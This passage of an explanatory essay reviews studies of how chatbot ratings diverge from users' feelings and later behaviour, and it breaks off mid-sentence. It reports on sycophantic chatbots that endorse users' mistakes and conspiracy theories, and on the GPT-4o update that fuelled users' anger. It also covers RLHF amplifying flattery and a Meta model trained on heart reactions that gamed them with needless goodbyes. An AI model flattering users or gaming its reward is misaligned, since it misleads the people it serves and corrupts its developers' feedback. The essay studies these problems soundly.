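In a randomised trial of 682 patients, published in 2003, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested how much the ending matters. For half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. These patients rated the pain of the final moments at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the other group. They also rated the whole experience as less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9, although the extra minutes had added discomfort.

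The researchers then checked who came back for another colonoscopy. Over a median of 5.3 years, 43% of patients returned. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the group with the longer ending. That would raise a return rate of 40% to about 48%. The result was barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be much smaller.

In this trial, behaviour followed the remembered judgement rather than the sum of the momentary feelings. If ratings and return visits agree, then, both might reflect the same bias. A chatbot that ended every long, frustrating conversation with a warm message could improve both measures without improving the rest of the conversation.

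### Predicted happiness and choice

People can also choose an option that they don't expect to make them happiest. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) presented hypothetical choices to 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One choice was between an $80,000 job that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep and a $140,000 job that allowed six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which they thought would leave them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers matched 83% of the time on average.

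Agreement was highest when little was at stake. Among students who expected either an apple or an orange to make them happier than the other, 95% chose that fruit. For the choice between sleep and income, about 75% chose the option they thought would make them happier, and nearly all the rest expected to be happier with more sleep but would take the money. For the choice between following a passion and a more practical career, only 62% of answers matched. Another 35% expected to be happier following their passion but chose the practical career.

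These mismatches are too one-sided to be random error. In all seven scenarios that offered more money for some sacrifice, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped explain choices, although a person's own happiness remained the best single predictor. Someone who picks the practical career isn't necessarily making a mistake, because they may value other things besides happiness.

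Agreement can be high partly because one option is popular. In the national sample, 92% of people gave matching answers about sleep and income. But 81% thought the job with more sleep would make them happier and 75% would choose it, so about 66% would have matched even if the two answers had been unrelated. People also answered both questions in words, often one after the other, without experiencing the outcome. Their actual feelings and choices might agree less often.

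### Reported feelings, faces and bodies

A developer who wanted to capture actual feelings could use self-reports, facial expressions or bodily signals, but these don't always agree. Iris Mauss and colleagues compared all three in "The Tie That Binds?" (2005). Participants watched a film that first amused and then saddened them, while the researchers recorded second by second their reported feelings, facial expressions, and physical responses such as heart activity and sweating.

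Reported feelings and facial expressions were closely related over time within each person. Physical responses were only modestly related to either. A racing heart can come from excitement, fear or effort, so it is a poor guide to whether someone is amused.

The more amused people felt, the more closely their faces and bodies agreed, but there was no such pattern for sadness. The film was designed to produce strong emotions, whereas an answer about a tax form may produce hardly any, so a rater's face is likely to be less informative than the faces in this study.

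### Wanting without liking

Feeling and behaviour can also disagree because pleasure and the drive to seek it depend on partly different brain processes. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls the pleasure "liking" and the drive "wanting". Most of the evidence comes from rats and mice, which can't report their feelings but lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers measure liking by these expressions and wanting by the animals' efforts to get food.

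Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive reward-seeking. Dopamine is a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they licked their lips as much as ordinary rats when the researchers put sugar in their mouths. They apparently still liked sugar but no longer wanted it.

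More dopamine has the opposite effect. Mice with a mutation that raises their dopamine levels went after a sweet reward more quickly and directly than ordinary mice, but showed no more pleasure when they tasted it. Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine activity, into rats' nucleus accumbens. A cue that the rats had learned to associate with sugar then made them work much harder for it, but they too showed no more signs of liking it.

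Kruglanski and colleagues apply the distinction between wanting and liking to people. Someone with an addiction may want a drug intensely although it no longer gives them pleasure, and someone who has just eaten may like their favourite dish without wanting any more of it. But Kruglanski and colleagues treat wanting as a result of liking a future state more than the present one. In Berridge's experiments, wanting rose or fell while liking stayed the same, so a difference in liking can't fully explain wanting.

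These experiments show that wanting and liking can diverge, but not how often they do so in ordinary users. The animals had brain damage or mutations, or were given drugs, and in everyday life people mostly want what they like. The experiments also suggest that the useful signal in the forecasts from brain activity may have reflected wanting more than liking, because it came from the accumbens. That would explain why ratings of feeling often failed to capture it. But the accumbens also contains small areas that increase liking, so this is only a possibility.

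### Conditions that widen the gap

Circumstances can stop people from acting even on a firm opinion. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) combined 797 studies and found that social pressure and difficulty weaken the link between attitudes and behaviour. At average levels of both, the correlation was 0.41. A user may sincerely approve of a plan to run every morning but never start because running is hard.

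Habit can also weaken the link between judgement and behaviour. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, concluded that intentions guide behaviour mainly when people haven't learned the behaviour well or when circumstances are unstable or difficult. A new user who opens a chatbot has probably made a decision to use it, but once they have opened it at the same desk every morning for a year, doing so may reveal little about what they now think of it.

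Judgement and behaviour should therefore agree most closely when someone evaluates a specific act that they can easily carry out soon, such as pasting a formula into a spreadsheet. They should agree much less when a general opinion of a product is compared with a single visit, or approval of advice with the effort of following it. Judgement is likely to differ most from feeling after long conversations that end well, and behaviour from feeling in habitual use, where people may still want to use a product they no longer enjoy. Return visits are the weakest evidence of enjoyment for the people who return most often, who also supply the most behavioural data.

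## How first reactions to AI compare with later feelings and behaviour

Studies of factory workers, colonoscopy patients and rats can suggest when judgement, feeling and behaviour will diverge, but people might react differently to chatbots. Since late 2025, several research teams have tested whether the three diverge when people use chatbots. Some followed people through weeks of conversations, and others compared users' approval of a chatbot with what they did or intended to do afterwards.

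### A month with warm and cold versions of one model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. Adding the full vector made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences of its own and show a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. For the other three versions, they added half the vector, subtracted half or left the model unchanged. In tests, the vector's effect persisted when a simulated user asked for a different manner, whereas users can often talk a chatbot out of a written instruction to be friendly.

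The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the census in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were randomly assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters, and the other half to debate UK policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a survey about a month later.

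After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was. Once a week they also rated statements about attachment, such as one about feeling sad that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Warm versions' average lead | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 | The lead shrank |
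| How helpful the model was | 0.2 (not significant) | No detectable change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster with warmth |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster with warmth |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 at the end | Not tracked week by week |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness was 11 points in the first conversation and 4 in the twentieth. Participants' ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while their ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 steps from the first session to the twentieth, that adds up to

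$$19 \times (0.17 + 0.19) \approx 6.8$$

points, and slightly more than half of it came from people warming to a manner they had at first found dull. A rater who compares the two styles once can't report that change.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for AI companionship all peaked when Kirk and colleagues added half the vector, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model was equivalent to adding 0.28 of the vector. Commercial models may therefore be approaching the level of warmth that people find most appealing.

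### Evidence that people wanted more

As the appeal of the warm versions faded, their users became sadder about conversations ending. They also finished the month more inclined to seek AI companionship than users of the cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting can persist while liking declines, much as one could change without the other in Berridge's animals.

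Nearly all the researchers' evidence of wanting is self-reported, however. Their main measure, which they call separation distress, is based on agreement with one statement about sadness, which is a feeling rather than an attempt to get more of something. The increase came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a paid daily task. Attendance can't show whether people wanted to come back, because the researchers paid them to.

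The only behavioural measure came at the end. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. About 44% said goodbye. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, so people's reported feelings were somewhat related to their behaviour. But the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions, partly because many users of the coldest version said goodbye too. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation. That comparison is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, and some goodbyes may have been just politeness.

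Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, a pattern the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. Overall, wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. The observed share is lower, which means liking and wanting moved in the same direction somewhat more often than they would by chance.

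The comparison between versions is better evidence because it uses random assignment. The warm versions produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users. Warm conversations about emotional matters produced one extra case for every 11 users, compared with cold conversations about policy.

The AI's warmth made no discernible difference to participants' answers on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, which they completed before and after the month. The warm versions improved people's mood slightly more than the cold ones straight after a conversation, but this benefit faded.

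The topic did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. The emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help rather than caused harm, although this comparison again lacks random assignment.

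### Whether usefulness is the safer question

Kirk and colleagues' results give defenders of considered judgement some support. Users' ratings of helpfulness showed no difference between the warm and cold versions, either at first or a month later. But a developer who relied on new users' ratings of how engaging each version was would have overestimated the warm versions' final lead almost threefold.

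Helpfulness ratings also matched the results for emotional health more closely than engagingness ratings did. Neither helpfulness nor emotional health differed between warm and cold versions of the model, or between versions with and without a memory of earlier conversations. Both were lower for emotional topics, where participants rated the model 4.3 points less helpful on average. Participants rated the warm versions as more engaging, although warmth had no benefit for emotional health, and engagingness ratings did not differ overall between topics. Three comparisons between groups are too few to show that helpfulness ratings predict wellbeing, especially when two of them showed no difference in either.

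A stable rating can also be wrong. Someone who trusts confident answers may rate a chatbot as helpful every day for a month without checking any of its advice, and the paper reports no test of whether the advice worked. Helpfulness ratings were also not stable in every respect. Those for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for policy debates, a faster decline than for engagingness.

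The steering vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. In tests over a slightly wider range than the trial used, the rate of sycophantic answers rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. Some of the warm versions' appeal may therefore have come from the fact that they agreed with users more. When users ask about their own conduct, agreement can influence how they judge an answer's quality as well as how they feel.

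### Agreement that people mistake for quality

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a personal conflict. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

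Participants who received support felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. This willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the experiments with imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts.

Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive replies. In a preprint covering two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants gave the sycophantic AI 9% higher ratings for quality and 13% higher ratings for their likelihood of using it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. They had written down their impressions before giving these ratings, so a little reflection did not remove the preference. Many described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair, and other participants described the critical AI this way about as often.

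Whether a developer collected quality ratings, trust or intentions to return, the sycophantic AI would have scored higher. All three measures could reflect people's pleasure at being told they were right, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would normally be. None would have shown that people were less likely to apologise to a friend or relative.

The experiments have weaknesses as evidence of harm. For the real conflicts, the researchers told the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The 10% gap is therefore the difference between a supportive model and a critical one, and the result for a neutral model might fall anywhere between the two. Nobody outside these conflicts had judged who was at fault, so some people may have been right not to apologise. All three experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and the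 researchers didn't check whether anyone apologised.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly, human-like style and a more mechanical one, which helps separate the effect of agreement from that of warmth. The style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a sycophantic model sound less affectionate would therefore probably not solve the problem.

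### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one rather than a critical one. The neutral AI presented several points of view without siding with or against the user. Across five studies with 3,075 participants, they examined what people want from an adviser, what a sycophantic AI gives them, and how it affects their view of the people they know.

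In the first study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated the kinds of support they would want. They valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both.

Another 391 people discussed such a situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. They rated the sycophantic version higher for emotional support, by 0.54 standard deviations, and for validation, by 0.73. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives did not differ significantly. People could apparently distinguish being supported from being informed when asked about each separately. Broader questions may mix the two, because participants in a later study found conversations with the sycophantic AI more helpful overall. This could also explain why Cheng and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings for quality. Flattery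 may raise ratings less when a form asks whether a reply gave raters a new perspective than when it asks how good the reply was.

The third study, with 592 people, measured what participants expected from a friend, relative or partner after talking to the AI. Those who had used the sycophantic version thought it would take more effort to get that person to understand them, and were more likely to feel they had talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations.

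The fourth study tested whether such effects last. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those assigned an AI had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

By the end, participants with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Participants with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. But they spent no less time with other people, so measuring only that behaviour would have missed these differences.

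The drop in satisfaction is modest, and the researchers had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Participants with the sycophantic AI felt almost as understood by it as by the people they knew. In the researchers' statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The AI may have made other people seem less satisfying by raising the standard of comparison, but the analysis can't rule out that something else changed both the gap and satisfaction.

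Participants also felt more understood as the three weeks went on, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a similar measure fell, and it fell faster when the chatbot was warmer. The conflict is hard to resolve because the two studies used different questions, countries and schedules, and varied different chatbot traits. People may tire of a chatbot's jokes and displays of emotion sooner than they tire of its agreement. If so, asking people to repeat a rating after a month would expose an overly warm manner more readily than sycophancy.

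In the last study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each of the unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from random choice. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen version had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. This is an unusually clear case of a feeling deciding a choice that a dataset would record simply as a preference.

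### Approval before and after users act

Participants in experiments know that researchers are watching, and they seldom have much to lose by taking an AI's advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might undermine users' control over their own lives. They looked for the risk that users would come to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that didn't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human labels.

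Severe risks were rare. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, a severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, compared with one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. In many of these conversations, users had asked the chatbot to confirm a suspicion, decide who was right or write a message for them to send.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

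The share of thumbs up was well below average when the text suggested that the risk had become real and users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then returned to say that they regretted it at once or that the words hadn't been their own.

False beliefs were the exception. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, then cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they suspected, yet still rated these conversations more favourably than average. Someone whose message drives away a partner can see that it failed, but someone who believes their partner is spying on them may see the break-up as a lucky escape. Later feedback can correct an early rating only if the person recognises what went wrong, and a false belief can prevent that.

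The fall in approval after people acted shows that some users turned against advice they had followed, but not how often this happens. Sharma and colleagues often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed users who acted on advice and never mentioned it, whether those users were happy with the result or regretted it.

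The comparison also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Anthropic adds that people who leave feedback may not be typical and probably rate the best and worst conversations most often.

### Whether reward models share the users' taste

If developers trained on these thumbs ratings, a reward model might learn to favour risky replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing N selects more strongly for responses the reward model scores highly, so any preference for risky replies should become more visible.

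Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite replies that would take over the user's judgement. The researchers kept the 360 prompts most likely to draw such replies and collected 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model then labelled each response for disempowerment. For example, if a user asked whether they were wrong to leave a partner, a direct verdict would count as disempowering, but a reply that helped the user consider their own values would not.

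Selecting responses with the reward model did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The model apparently lacked the preference for such replies that the raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggested, but it did not reliably prevent them either. For comparison, the researchers simulated a reward model that always avoided disempowering replies when an alternative was available.

The labels were noisy, which would hide a small effect in either direction. Sharma and colleagues found some replies labelled differently for no apparent reason, and others whose label depended only on a phrase such as "but you know best". Some users may also sincerely want a direct verdict, and giving one isn't always a mistake. The result applies to one company's reward model on deliberately difficult prompts, so we can't infer from it what other developers' models have learned.

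### When use changes the next choice

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that using an AI can change what people choose next. All the comparisons above don't account for this, because they treat users' preferences as fixed, whether or not users express them accurately.

In two of their experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned partners at random regardless of preference, except that the software moved people to the AI if no human partner was free within three minutes. Each pair exchanged messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

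People who had wanted an AI and got one rated the conversation more highly than those who talked to a person. Those who had wanted a person but got the AI generally rated it no better than a human partner. An automated grader scored the AI as equally empathetic in both cases, so people rated much the same behaviour differently depending on which partner they had wanted.

Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose for a future emotional experience. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a person.

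Talking to an AI appears to have changed people's preferences much less than talking to a person did. Based on the group sizes that Shi and colleagues report, about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one at the start, and that share rose by only about two points. Of those who talked to a person, about 62% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Most of the difference between the groups therefore arose because talking to a person made people keener on humans. People in that group had found their partners much less judgemental than they expected. The comparison is approximate, since the later question specified a human stranger and a future experience.

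Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and separately whether they would choose a human, to talk about personal issues.

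| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Their own choice | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

Across all three groups, the share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Daily use of ChatGPT alone didn't cause the shift, because preferences barely changed in the non-personal group. Participants whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose an AI afterwards, although people who already felt drawn to the chatbot may have invited more validation.

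These results describe people who kept up a daily routine, fewer than half of the 2,539 who enrolled. Their choices were survey answers, so the study doesn't show whether anyone later confided in ChatGPT instead of a friend.

### Why later behaviour is not an independent check

A second measurement is most useful as a check on the first when the first did not influence it. Later behaviour is often not independent of early ratings, because those ratings affect which chatbot people use, and using it changes what they want.

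Shi and colleagues' short experiments show that people's later choices can be misleading evidence of whether they were given the right option. After talking to an AI, 70.1% of participants chose an AI for next time, and after talking to a person, 54.5% chose a person. A company that gave everyone an AI and a charity that gave everyone a human listener would therefore each find that most users preferred what they had been given, and each could cite this as proof that its original decision was right.

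The same thing can happen with two versions of a chatbot. Suppose new users find a warm version more engaging, so the developer releases it. A month later, more of them say they want AI companionship, and the developer takes this to confirm the first ratings. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that using the warm version for a month would have produced some of this demand. If the developer then trains the next version on the new preferences, that version will learn partly from the effects of the last one, much as X's feed could learn from users whose political opinions it had already changed.

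A change in preference can be an improvement. People who have never confided in an AI may underestimate it, and experience can correct them. After talking to the AI, participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments thought it offered more emotional support than they had expected, including those who had wanted a person. If the AI really did support them well, their later choices were better informed than their first ones. Experience may also lead someone to prefer a chatbot because other people now seem too much effort. Their choice looks the same, but most people would hesitate to call that change learning.

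Even a randomised comparison of return visits can't show whether people come back because the AI is useful or because they are attached to it, so researchers also need to measure outcomes other than choice. Kirk and colleagues used wellbeing questionnaires, and their results don't support the idea that people were drawn to warmth because it was good for them, but four weeks may be too short for a benefit or a harm to appear.

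Researchers could also give people several weeks with each version, in varying order, before asking them to choose. None of these studies did so. Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three versions, but only for three exchanges each, too few for the novelty of a warm manner to fade. Even after longer trials, people's choices would reflect the standards they had come to expect from the last version they used. For advice about a conflict, researchers could also ask the other person involved whether things had improved, since the chatbot could not have flattered them.

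## What models learn from immediate and from delayed feedback

Even if raters prefer flattery to honesty only slightly, a model trained on their ratings can end up flattering most users, because training makes traits more common if they tend to earn a higher reward. Meta and OpenAI have both run into this problem after training chatbots on users' immediate reactions. Some researchers therefore want people to judge a response only after seeing its consequences.

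### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this growth mathematically. In the ideal case, training turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into a new one by giving each response $y$ extra weight according to its reward $r(y)$:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tilt, $\beta$, is how strongly training pushes the model towards reward. It is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker.

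Suppose that half of a model's replies flatter the user, and that the reward model scores flattering replies 1 point higher than the others. At a tilt of 1, the share of flattering replies becomes

$$\frac{e}{e+1} \approx 0.731$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 point means that raters choose the flattering reply 73.1% of the time. At a tilt of 1, the model flatters equally often. At a tilt of 3 it flatters 95% of the time, although the raters' preference is no stronger. With a gap of 0.2, raters choose flattery only 55% of the time, but at a tilt of 10 the model flatters 88% of the time.

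For a small tilt, the change in any trait $g$ is approximately the tilt multiplied by the covariance of the trait and the reward under the starting policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[g]-\mathbb{E}_0[g] \approx \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_0(g,r)$$

A trait's covariance with reward is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to get higher rewards, even if the trait is not the reason for the reward. If raters like reassurance, and reassuring replies happen to contain more exclamation marks, training will also add exclamation marks.

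If a reply either has the trait or lacks it, the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$, where $p$ is the share of replies with the trait and $\Delta$ is how much more reward those replies get on average. For the flattery example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, which predicts a rise from 50% to 75%, close to the exact 73.1%. If 2% of the replies had been flattering, the same reward would have raised the share to only 5%. So if a model almost never makes a certain mistake, training that rewards the mistake makes it only slightly more common, at least at first.

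The approximation can give the wrong direction of change when training is strong. Suppose half of a model's replies are honest and half are flattering. Honest replies always score 1, while nine in ten flattering replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Flattering replies then average 0.5, and a tilt of 0.1 lowers their share from 50% to 49%. But a tilt of 1 raises it from 50% to 85%, because the few replies that score 5 gain so much weight. A developer who had tested only weak training would wrongly expect strong training to reduce flattery.

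The gap in reward originates with the raters. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, its direction depends on the average log odds in comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Suppose an agreeing reply beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but loses to the tenth, an unusually clear one, 99% of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54% of the votes, yet the average log odds are

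$$\frac{9\ln 1.5 + \ln(1/99)}{10} \approx -0.09$$

and the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average. A few excellent corrections in the data can outweigh many mild votes for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, an arrangement Lambert lists as an open question. People who write a misconception into a prompt usually hold it, and raters may favour a reply that repeats their own misconception.

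The researchers measured how common the problem is by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the error had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, increasing N in best-of-N sampling produced more agreement with the error, while on the rest it produced less.

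Most prompts therefore favoured correction, but a model still agreed with users' errors more often after RLHF than before. This could be because reward gaps were large on a minority of prompts, or because real training lacks the unlimited data and perfect optimisation assumed in the ideal case. The result is at least consistent with a survey by Cheng and colleagues, in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

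### Why more labels don't remove the bias

Over-optimisation can arise because the reward model predicts raters' preferences badly or because raters favour something that isn't good for users. Collecting more labels reduces only the first error.

Most of the quantitative research concerns that first error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes an influential 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used one fixed reward model in place of people's true preferences. They trained a second reward model on the fixed model's labels, then trained a policy against the second model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the fixed model rose at first, roughly with the square root of the distance, and then fell.

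Aouad and colleagues asked how the number of labels changes this. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on how far the policy may move, the best achievable gain was roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, provided the developer also lets the policy move further. A policy that moves further than the labels support may exploit the reward model's mistakes.

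These experiments define the source of the labels as correct. But users may be wrong, and more labels would then only make the reward model better at reproducing their bias, as with the strained raters. Collecting fresh labels during training has the same limitation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

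### A chatbot trained on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta used heart emojis from people talking to its Meta AI chatbot. Users could press and hold a message to add a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta's reward model predicted these hearts very well.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention, defined as still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of messages a new user hearted on the first day went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but someone who is enthusiastic about chatbots may both tap hearts and come back, whatever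 the replies are like.

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples, after raising the share of hearted messages to 10%. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. The model also scored justified refusals low, since people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

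They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as predicted from expert annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected responses to at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
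|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is statistically clear, but it only raises hearts from 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. If hearts caused retention at the rate found in the first analysis, this increase would raise the odds of a user staying by about 0.02%. The trial measured hearts, so it can't show whether retention rose or fell.

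Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score fell, even though hearts and helpfulness had generally gone together in the researchers' data. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to competition between the two goals, since training that went towards earning hearts could not also go towards improving helpfulness. The score came from a reward model, so it doesn't measure how much less useful people found the replies.

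The covariance argument would predict the farewells. People often heart the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Training made such messages more common, whether or not the conversation was over. In one case, the model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

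The figures for "bye" include appropriate farewells, so they overstate how often the chatbot ended conversations needlessly. They also match the simple formula in direction but not in size. The odds of a "bye" were 2.8 times the baseline with a weight of 0.1 and 4.0 times with a weight of 0.3. If tripling the weight had tripled the tilt, as the formula predicts, the second figure would have been about 22. Meta's method mixed three tasks and repeatedly trained on the best of four responses, which is quite different from the ideal case.

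Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the problem, and they suggest rewarding hearts only where helpfulness is already high. But if no one had read the conversations, the company might have mistaken the version with the most hearts for the best one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made roughly that mistake three months before Meta's paper appeared. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April.

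The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the primary signal scores flattery at −0.3 and the thumbs signal scores it at +1. With a tenth of the weight on thumbs, the total is

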